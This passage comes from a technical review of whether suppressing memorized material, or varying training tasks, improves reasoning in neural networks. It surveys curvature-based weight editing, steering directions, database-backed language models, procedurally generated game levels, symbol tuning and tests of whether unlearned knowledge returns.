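On sums where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, a model trained the ordinary way got 3.2% right and one trained with SART got 95.8%. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy was 19.4% with ordinary training, 54.6% with the best rival method and 87.9% with SART. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% and altering the weight updates alone reached 40.5%, so most of the improvement required both.

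In one respect this is a better test than FARL's, because a model that relies on the shortcut can't do well on it. But the model had only 3.2 million weights, about a two-thousandth as many as R1-Qwen-7B, and the shortcuts were simple rules, not stored answers to particular problems. SART scored 92.5% overall and 87.9% where the shortcut fails in the main results, but the same settings scored 87.6% and 74.2% in the search used to choose them, so its advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

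SART also used 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, while most of the training examples followed the shortcut. The method could therefore use the validation set to determine which rule to prefer, and a trainer would rarely have such a set. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary model train on those 500 examples too. To apply SART to a large language model, someone would first have to collect problems that no memorized shortcut can solve, and with enough of those, the trainer could train the model on them directly.

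## Can memorized material be cut out without losing skill?

FARL and SART steer what a model learns next. Researchers can also cut memorized material out of a trained model's weights and measure what it can still do. If memory and skill are separable, the model should stop reciting its training text but still be able to solve problems.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They had no list of what the model had memorized and where in its weights, so they needed a general sign of memorization there.

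### How to find the weights that hold memories

They used curvature as the sign. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. After training, nudging the weights by a small amount t in some direction raises the loss by roughly ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. A small nudge therefore raises the loss a lot when c is large and barely changes it when c is close to zero, meaning the direction is flat.

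For a single memorized passage, the curvature is very high in some directions, because a slight change to the right weights garbles the passage. But Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which makes it higher in directions that many examples share than in directions that hold one memory. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and one direction matters only for reciting one of them. Its curvature is 100 for that example and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. Another direction belongs to a method that all 1,000 examples use, with a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1, ten times as high.

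Calculating every curvature exactly is impractical in a large model, because the full table has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. An approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with two much smaller tables for each weight matrix, which is a grid of weights that turns one set of signals into another. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. At each weight matrix, record the signals going in and the gradients at the output, which measure how much the loss would change if the output changed.
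2. Summarize in one table, A, how strongly the input signals occur together, and in another, G, the same for the gradients.
3. Find the main patterns in each table (its eigenvectors) and the strength of each pattern (its eigenvalue). Each pairing of an output pattern with an input pattern is one component of the weight matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two strengths.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

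For example, if the patterns in G have strengths 4 and 1 and those in A have strengths 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first component makes up 60% of the total of 20, so the edit zeroes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They chose these layers by testing the edit on passages they knew the model had memorized, but ranking the components doesn't require knowing which passages are memorized.

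### What a language model loses

To test recitation, they gave the model the start of passages it had memorized and checked whether it continued them word for word. It went from reciting nearly all of them to reciting 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. They then compared the edited model's scores on other tasks with its original scores:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
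|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied source | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit removed most of the recitation and left logic nearly intact, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the view that skill depends on memory. But it hurt arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, more than it hurt factual recall.

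After the edit, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one of these problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, and added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. After the edit, it wrote the same reasoning word for word, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220.

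The model still set up the right addition, so its plan for solving the problem had survived, but it had lost something the plan depended on. Similarly, a child who knows to split 14 × 6 into 10 × 6 and 4 × 6 will still get it wrong without knowing 4 × 6. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, also compares the model to people, who rely on memorized tables for mental arithmetic.

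The model may not have memorized its sums, though. The edit removes components that few examples use, and these could include a precise procedure for adding numbers. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. One way to decide between them would be to test the original and edited models on sums of five-digit numbers, which are too numerous to memorize. If only the original model can do them, the edit must have damaged a procedure.

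The edit's effect on facts similarly depended on how often the model uses them. The edited model did about as well as before on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its score on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Feldman's theorem is about rare, unpredictable items like the chief executives.

The edited model did worse overall on BigBench-Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, even though the upper end of the range for logic was 106%. It improved on five tasks, did equally well on four and got worse on 18, and its average fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. Much of that drop came from two tasks, counting objects and multistep arithmetic, but scores on the other 25 still fell by about one point on average. These results don't support Karpathy's expectation that a "cognitive core" would reason better with fewer memories.

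The largest improvement was in evaluating logical expressions, where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues print one of the corrected answers, and its reasoning is wrong. The expression is "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The edited model split it in the wrong place and decided that "False or not (True)" is true, but reached the right answer despite both mistakes. One example can't explain the whole gain, but it is a reason to doubt that the model got better at logic.

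The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. An earlier method, BalancedSubnet, raised perplexity by a similar amount. It learns from a list of memorized passages which individual weights to switch off. It cut recitation of the listed kind of passage to 6%, but the model could still recite 60% of the historical quotations, and when the method did block a passage, the model often wrote "measure measure measure" instead. The model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K, so this narrower cut preserved more arithmetic skill but left more memorized text in place.

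The edit comes after training, so it shows which abilities survive the loss of memorized material but doesn't show which abilities a model would develop if it had to learn without that material. Goodfire suggests making the cut and then training a few of the lost abilities back in, which would come closer to testing this. If the model relearned arithmetic in a form that more of its weights share, the cut would have done some good. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have deleted the memories, which may come back with further training.

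### When cutting memories makes a model better

Merullo and colleagues found a clearer improvement in an image classifier. They gave random labels to 10% of its training photographs. No rule predicts a random label, so the classifier could learn those labels only by memorizing them.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the random label it was trained on | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for those photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% |
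| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The higher accuracy on new photographs is a gain in transfer, with no extra training. The same kind of network trained without any random labels got 77.2% of new photographs right, so the cut recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the random labels. But the memories removed here were errors that the researchers planted, whereas a memorized "24" for 4 × 6 is correct, and so are most of the rare labels in an ordinary dataset.

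Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in small networks, where they could calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of photographs. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so directions with the highest curvature left accuracy on the photographs close to its maximum, while the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. In the last layer, every direction that helped with photographs helped equally with noise, so the two couldn't be separated.

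The text or images used to measure curvature matter too. When Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels and measured curvature only on the correctly labelled ones, cutting flat directions separated the true task from the memorized errors well. When they included the wrongly labelled photographs in the measurement, the separation weakened in one of the later layers and broke down across the whole network. A trainer often won't know which examples to leave out. The result is also relevant to the sheep problem, because a skill will look like a memory if the sample of text rarely requires it. Measuring OLMo's curvature on text full of sums might protect its arithmetic.

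Their last experiment is the closest to this report's question, because the memorized material was a true shortcut. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, on sequences of number pairs, with each sequence generated by a hidden rule. A simplified example is (1, 3), (2, 6), (4, ?), where the rule is to multiply by 3. The network can work out the rule from the pairs, an approach that also works for rules it has never seen, or it can memorize the limited set of rules used in training and recognize which one fits.

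When trained on few rules, the network first got better at unfamiliar rules, then got worse as it began to rely on the set it had memorized. Bernstein and colleagues then removed the flat directions from one of its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately. The network got worse at the familiar rules but regained about half of the performance on unfamiliar rules that it had lost since its best point in training. The same cut in an attention layer only made performance worse.

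Removing a memorized shortcut can therefore improve performance on new problems, at least in a small network with an artificial task. But the network had performed even better earlier in training, so stopping then would have avoided the decline entirely. Similarly, correct labels would have improved the image classifier more than any edit.

### A switch between recall and reasoning

A model might also store both memories and methods, and have an internal signal that makes it more likely to use one or the other. Yan and colleagues found neurons in Qwen that act somewhat like this signal for memorized test problems. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for a general version in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

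They had GPT-4o rate exam questions by how much reasoning each one needs, and sorted them into two sets. As a model reads a question, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Hong and colleagues took the state at the last word of each question, averaged it over the reasoning questions, and subtracted the average over the memory questions:

r = (mean state for reasoning questions) − (mean state for memory questions)

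Adding αr to the model's state h pushes the model towards reasoning if α is positive and towards recall if α is negative. The same direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects and in several languages, with programming problems near the boundary. In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating.

Pushing a model toward reasoning or memory, whichever the task required, usually raised its score. Pushing LLaMA3-8B toward reasoning raised its score from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning half of the exam questions and from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. Pushing it toward memory raised its score on the memory half from 41.1% to 48.3%.

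These gains probably overstate how well the method works. Hong and colleagues chose the sign of α for each dataset according to whether it needed reasoning or memory, and tuned the size of α on separate questions from the same sources. The models' baseline scores were also unusually low. OLMo2-7B got 11.5% on GSM8K in their setup and 12.3% after the push, while Merullo and colleagues got 67.5% from what appears to be the same model before their edit. When a setup elicits so little of a model's ability, almost any helpful change may raise the score.

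In another test, Hong and colleagues picked 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r didn't match their rating. After the push, the model got 21% right. But because it had started at zero by design, any change to its answers could only raise its score.

The results on GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, are more convincing. Pushing the models towards recall lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised some GSM8K scores. Both effects would be expected if the models had memorized some of the original problems. Pushing towards reasoning raised scores on both tests.

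The push doesn't delete anything from the model or teach it anything new, so the model behaves as before once α returns to zero. If the gains are real, they support the view that blocking recall changes what a model tends to do, because these models could already solve the extra problems but weren't doing so.

### Fifteen forgotten cities

In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) make the boldest claim for removing knowledge. They hypothesize that a model must forget facts to develop a "pure neural logic core", and report that a model began to reason in a more structured way after forgetting some.

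The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 15 facts about which country a city is in. A simple classifier, called a probe, was used to predict the city's country from the model's internal state at layer 20, while training changed the model to make the probe fail. Training also penalized the model for giving the right country from memory, rewarded it for giving the right country when a supplied text contained it, and kept its other outputs close to the original model's.

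The forgetting worked by Peng and colleagues' measures. The model's recall of the 15 facts fell from 100% to zero, and the probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, or one in 15, which is no better than chance. The model still answered every question when it had the text, but so did a version trained to use the text but not to forget the facts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the facts could remain in other layers, or in a form that a simple probe can't read.

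The claim about reasoning is based on two problems from GSM8K. The original model solved both correctly and showed its steps in ordinary sentences, while the altered model set out its working under headings such as "Step 1". Peng and colleagues give no accuracy score for the altered model on GSM8K.

Forgetting 15 facts also seems unlikely to free a noticeable amount of capacity in a model with half a billion weights. Peng and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation, that the part of the training meant to keep the model's outputs stable made it wordier. They also found little interference between learning the facts and learning another task, but that task was reading answers from a text, not mathematics. The experiment shows that training can suppress a few chosen facts in a small model, but it provides almost no evidence that forgetting them improved the model's reasoning.

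### Keeping facts out from the start

A better test of Karpathy's proposal would be to train a model that never stores the facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* by moving facts into a database before pretraining. When the training text gives Napoleon's date of birth, for instance, they insert a database lookup before it that returns the date. The model learns to write the lookup and use the result, but the loss excludes the returned date's tokens, so memorizing the date doesn't lower the loss.

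The largest model with a database, which has 382 million weights, scored 31.9% on a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. With its database switched off, the first model scored 12.8%. On five tests of common sense and language understanding, the two models averaged 37.8% and 37.7%, respectively.

That looks like a clean separation of facts from ability, but guessing would score 30.7% on those five tests. Both models were so close to the floor that a sizeable difference in ability might not have shown. *Co-LMLM*, the successor from the same university, gives a better comparison because its models trained on far more text:

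| Models with 360 million weights, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text | Ordinary model | Facts in a database | Same model, database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| Harder factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Average of the five understanding tests | 55.0% | 55.1% | Not reported |

With its database off, this model had about half as much knowledge as the ordinary one. A version trained only on Wikipedia averaged 40.6% on the five tests, slightly below the ordinary model's 41.8%.

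The model with fewer stored facts neither pulled ahead nor fell behind, which fits poorly with both Karpathy's view that such facts hold models back and Mowshowitz's view that skill depends on them. But the five tests require little reasoning over several steps and include no competition mathematics or programming. Zhao and colleagues describe complex reasoning as an open challenge for this kind of model. The model was also far from a bare core, because the database held names, dates and places but left the model free to memorize sums, phrases and common knowledge.

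*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), from DeepSeek, reports better reasoning after adding a module called Engram, which looks up stored information about short runs of words in a large table inside the model. The module raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU (a test of knowledge), 5.0 on BigBench-Hard, and 2.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper's explanation is that the early layers of an ordinary model use much of their computation to reconstruct familiar patterns, and that having a table do this leaves more layers available for reasoning.

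Engram supports half of Karpathy's argument, in that storing familiar material seems to compete with reasoning for space in the network. But the model still has the material, in a table it can look up at every word. When a fixed budget was split between the table and the rest of the network, a moderately sized table worked better than a very large one or none at all.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of reasoning. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) tested the same kind of lookup on six types of task in biology and chemistry, where recurring names and structures should make a table useful. The lookup helped on some tasks but not others, depending partly on what the model already knew.

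## Is it enough to change the tasks so that memory does not help?

A teacher who sets new multiplication problems every day makes a child's memorized answers useless without removing them. Interleaved practice, which mixes different types of problems, similarly makes a problem's place on the page useless as a cue for how to solve it. If changing the tasks also works for machines, trainers may not need to suppress memorized shortcuts.

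### Atari agents that replayed button presses

Researchers who train programs to play video games ran into memorization early. Many tested their programs, called agents, on old Atari games that always started in the same state and in which the same button presses always had the same result. An agent could get a high score by finding one good sequence of presses and repeating it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute that did this, occasionally trying a random press to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

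Their remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorized sequence that changes action ten times then has only a 6% chance of running as planned (0.75¹⁰). The table compares the Brute's average scores with those of DQN, a neural network that chooses each action from what is on the screen:

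| Game | Brute, ordinary game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions ruined the Brute's scores but didn't make DQN noticeably better. Machado and colleagues wanted this result because they were looking for a fairer test rather than a better way to train. The levels also stayed the same, so an agent could still learn what to do at each point in a game without learning to play an unfamiliar one.

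### The same amount of practice on more levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the levels themselves. In their game, CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so there is practically no limit to how many an agent can play. They trained agents for 256 million steps each on sets of different sizes, then tested them on new levels:

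| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Every agent got the same amount of practice, so the improvement on new levels came from the variety of levels they trained on, without anyone making them forget anything. This is stronger evidence of a gain in skill than FARL's 1.2 points, because the effect is large and Cobbe and colleagues repeated each run five times.

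The agents with only 100 levels played them in random order, so their practice was fully mixed, but they still memorized the levels. Shuffling familiar problems wasn't enough for these networks, which needed new ones.

The number of training levels agents needed to do well on new ones depended on the game. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took about 64,000 mazes to reach 98%. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new ones, which was higher than the memorizers scored on the levels they had practised.

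Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones. They also had agents play levels in a fixed order, starting again from the first after each failure. These agents got good at the first several levels, but playing levels in random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

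*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 research competition based on Procgen. The usual Procgen test allows only 200 or 500 training levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that agents trained with PPO, a standard method, still do significantly worse on new levels than on training levels in every game. That gap is partly deliberate, since there would be little to measure if the number of training levels were unlimited.

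These results suggest that suppression is unnecessary where a program can generate endless problems and check the answers. FARL reused its exam questions, so it would be useful to compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning that uses new questions on each pass. If ordinary training did as well as FARL, the unlearning step would be redundant. But someone would have to write the new questions, and law or biology questions are much harder to generate than mazes.

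### Labels that mean nothing

For language models, a trainer can sometimes make memory useless by changing only the answers. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by another for the model to label. The model can ignore the examples because it has already learned what those words mean. If the labels are "foo" and "bar", it has to infer from the examples what each label means.

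Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts like this. They used 22 sets of language tasks and about 30,000 arbitrary labels, then tested the models on 11 other tasks with labels they hadn't seen in training. When the prompts included instructions, the models got these shares right, where guessing would give 42.4%:

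| Model size (weights) | Meaningful labels, before | Meaningful labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

The models also improved at tasks unlike those in the training. In one set, the model had to infer what a function does to a list of numbers, such as removing the last item. Scores rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest, although the training included no numerical tasks. These tasks differ from the training more than one CoinRun level differs from another. However, the main comparison is with models that got no extra training, so some of the gain could come from more practice with examples in prompts.

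The training that improved the smallest model also made it 6.3 points worse when the labels were meaningful, apparently because the model had learned to disregard what it knew even when that would have helped. Training only on tasks where memory is useless may teach a model not to use it at all.

Another result looks more like the recovery of an old ability. When Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that "positive" meant negative, symbol tuning improved the models' ability to follow the swap by 26.5 to 34 points. But the original PaLM models could already do this to some extent, and lost the ability when Google trained them to follow instructions. Even after symbol tuning, the models on average did little better than chance.

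### From puzzles to mathematics

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on generated puzzles in the hope that the reasoning will transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such projects. Enigmata used 36 kinds of puzzle but also trained on mathematics, so its gains in mathematics could have come from either. Logic-RL and LogicPuzzleRL trained only on puzzles, but mostly measured success on a single attempt, which can't distinguish a new ability from more reliable use of an old one.

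Maniparambil and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle. The model first imitated correct solutions by a stronger model, then practised with reinforcement learning. None of this added training included mathematics. They tested the model on 100 hard olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each, and used a classifier to count how often it proposed something tentative or gave up on an approach and went back:

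| | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 | Tentative ideas per attempt | Reversals per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | Almost none | Almost none |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% | About 1.2 | About 0.4 |

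Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the number of problems the model could solve, but also reduced its exploratory steps by 70 to 80%, and by 95% or more on the training puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had become so good at these puzzles that its first approach usually worked, and considering others only wasted time. On hard mathematics problems, however, the first approach often fails.

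Changing the tasks has limited effect because a model that can't recall a new puzzle's solution can still pick up a habit that suits puzzles and not mathematics. The novelty bonus was meant to counteract that by giving extra reward to correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning, judged by their 100 most surprising tokens. The resulting model did much worse on Bridges, one type of training puzzle (46% compared with 79.5%), but better on hard mathematics.

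The evidence that reversals and tentative ideas caused the improvement is thin. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary one didn't, and missed nine that the ordinary one solved. On those 16, 24 of its 512 attempts succeeded, and only three of the 24 contained the recovery patterns supposed to explain the gain. With about 1.5 successes per problem, luck matters a lot, because a model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average will fail all 32 more than a third of the time.

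Much of the earlier improvement also came from imitating a stronger model. On the 2025 AIME, single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after imitation, and only to 29.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on the puzzles probably improved the model's use of mathematics it had already learned.

### Memorized patterns worth keeping

Even if every task is new, a learner can still memorize parts of solutions, and perhaps it should. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent should keep compact patterns that recur across many successful attempts and discard those that worked only once. In a household game, for example, the agent would keep "take, heat, deliver", which is useful for many meals, but not a particular route through the kitchen.

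The ReuseRL method collects successful attempts, finds recurring sequences of actions and stores them in a dictionary. It then deducts a small amount from the reward for each piece needed to describe an attempt, where a piece is either a single action or a stored sequence. "Explore, explore, take, heat, deliver" counts as five pieces at first, but as three once the dictionary contains "take, heat, deliver". The penalty applies only to successful attempts, so it never makes failing better than succeeding.

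A penalty on every step would also discourage wandering around, so Xu and colleagues tested that too:

| Success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Penalty on every step | Penalty on every piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in unfamiliar settings | 79.9% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Cooking from recipes | 75.0% | 64.0% | 81.7% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 68.5% | 77.0% | 80.4% |

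On the household and arithmetic tasks, most of the gain came from being brief. The extra 1.5 points on household tasks amount to two of 134 scenes. The cooking results are better evidence for reusable patterns. Agents under pressure to be brief followed the cookbook literally and cooked ingredients that were already cooked. Burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 21% after ordinary training.

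But a reusable pattern can become a shortcut too. When the dictionary drew on successes from earlier batches, patterns from easy recipes crowded out those needed for hard ones. The agent solved 9% of the hard recipes, compared with 18.5% when the dictionary used only the current batch. The models were small, with fewer than 2 billion weights, and the researchers had to define each game's basic actions by hand.

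The distinction is still useful for anyone trying to remove shortcuts. It resembles the distinction between memorized answers to whole problems and memorized components. Training on varied tasks automatically favours components, because they stay useful when whole answers don't.

### When another shortcut takes over

Changing the tasks makes only certain shortcuts useless, and the learner may fall back on others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this with pictures of city cars and country cars, which the learner had to tell apart by shape. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched in 95% of them.

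An ordinarily trained network classified about 98% of familiar kinds of picture correctly. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.3 when only the object was, and by about 69 when both were. A corrective method that used background labels reduced the loss from a misleading background to 4.2 points but increased the loss from a misleading object to 26.9.

It looks as if the network turned to the object once it could no longer use the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows mathematically that this isn't necessary. In a simple model, each cue adds to the score for the right answer when it points the right way and subtracts when it misleads, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car's shape has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. Randomizing a cue in training reduces its weight to zero and leaves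 the others unchanged:

| Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Background randomized | Object randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Background | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Object | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Both | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Randomizing the background makes the network wrong about pictures with a misleading object. The network relies on the object no more than before, but the background no longer offsets the object's effect. Randomizing the object instead makes the cues add up to the right answer for every picture. So a trainer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the genuine cue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

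In this model, removing another shortcut never makes the worst case worse. Alavi found the same in bird photographs where both the background and a watermark could mislead. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Li and colleagues' results mostly agree. The method that made their network less accurate when objects were misleading did help when both cues were misleading, reducing the drop in accuracy from 68.5 to 56.5 points.

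The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but part of it remains. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network could use eight shortcuts, and training made four of them useless. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer. The trainer also has to change the cue without changing the right answer. When 5% of the altered bird pictures showed the wrong kind of bird under the old label, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A puzzle generator that sometimes gives wrong solutions could do similar damage.

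Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts available to language models. Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem makes a memorized answer useless, but a model can still pick the operation based on a phrase such as "how many are left". To prevent that, the program that generates the problems has to vary the wording as well.

### Mixed practice in people and networks

*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, a 2018 experiment by Flesch and colleagues, suggests that shuffling a neural network's training data is not equivalent to interleaving a student's homework. People learned by trial and error to sort pictures of trees by two rules. Those who practised one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who practised both together. Standard neural networks did worse when trained on one rule at a time, because learning the second rule made them forget the first.

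In *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) tested a network on items with two features, like the length and angle of a line. In one version of the task, a simple rule separated the categories, such as short lines from long ones. In the other, the category depended on both features at once. Earlier research had found that people learn the simple rule better from blocked examples and the two-feature rule better from mixed ones. The network showed both patterns.

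A network can learn such a task in two ways. The first is to adjust its weights after each error, as in ordinary training. If all the examples of category A come first, the adjustments for B then overwrite what the network learned about A, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the examples prevents this. When the network learned only in this way, it did better with mixed examples in both versions.

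The network can also infer the rule from examples in its input without changing its weights, as a chatbot does when a prompt includes a few worked examples. Because no weights are overwritten, presenting related examples in blocks does no harm and may make the rule easier to spot. Russin and colleagues gave the network this ability by training it on many other rule-based tasks. It then learned new simple rules better from blocked examples, and its weights hardly changed because it made few errors. On the complicated division, inference failed, the errors caused large changes to the weights, and mixing the examples helped again.

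The network's preference for blocked examples isn't very surprising, since its training tasks were also blocked. The results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are more informative, because these older language models had no such training and still did better with blocked examples in a related task. They were shown where nine coloured animals belonged on a grid, then had to place 16 new combinations. The colour gave one coordinate and the animal the other, so a model could work out where to put a blue alligator from the positions of a blue elephant and a red alligator. People also do better at this task when the examples are blocked.

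This seems to conflict with the classroom trials, where mixed practice worked better even though mathematics follows rules. A likely reason is that teachers had already shown the students each method, and the mixed homework made them choose between methods and recall them. In the laboratory tasks, people had to discover the rule themselves, which is easier when similar cases come in a row. The word experiments that Brunmair and Richter reviewed, in which blocked practice worked better, fit this explanation.

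Mixing therefore helps networks and students for different reasons, and the homework trials don't show that shuffling a model's training data will make it reason. Shuffling may not be enough, since the CoinRun agents memorized 100 shuffled levels.

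## Does the suppressed knowledge return, and does the skill survive its return?

A learner may still have a memorized answer stored after training makes it useless by changing the tasks, or unlikely by penalizing it. Researchers have often studied how easily suppressed knowledge returns, but they have rarely checked whether a learner that got better at new problems while it couldn't rely on recall stays better once it can.

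### What a relearning test can show

In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long it took to relearn them. The "saving" is the reduction in learning time as a share of the original time. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, the saving is 25%. Ebbinghaus's saving was 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month.

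A saving in relearning time doesn't prove that the old list left a trace, because someone who has memorized hundreds of lists may be faster at memorizing any list. Thomas Nelson controlled for this in *Savings and Forgetting from Long-Term Memory* (1971). People learned pairs of numbers and words and returned weeks later. When they had forgotten a word, Nelson had them learn either the old pair or the same number with a new word. They learned the old pairs more easily, so they must have retained some memory of them.

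Networks need the same kind of comparison. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives a good example, with networks that read handwritten digits. One network learned all ten digits and then unlearned the digit 3. Another never saw a 3 in training. The experimenters then refitted only the last layer of each network, using examples of every digit:

| Network | 3s recognized | 3s recognized after refitting |
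|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Unlearned by a common method | 0% | 97.7% |
| Never trained on 3s | 0% | 95.3% |

The network that had never seen a 3 did almost as well as the unlearned network, presumably because the features it had learned for other digits also work for 3s. The first two rows alone therefore don't show that the unlearned network had kept nearly everything it knew about 3s. Only about two points of its recovery suggest a hidden memory. A different test, which compared the networks' internal features with the original's, distinguished the two networks better. It recovered 84% of the 3s from the unlearned network and 59% from the one that had never seen any.

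*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes the same problem for language models. If a model recovers a fact after 100 training steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model without the fact would need. An unlearning method could also slow all later learning without removing anything. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn. A long delay is convincing evidence of removal only if a model that never had the knowledge takes about as long.

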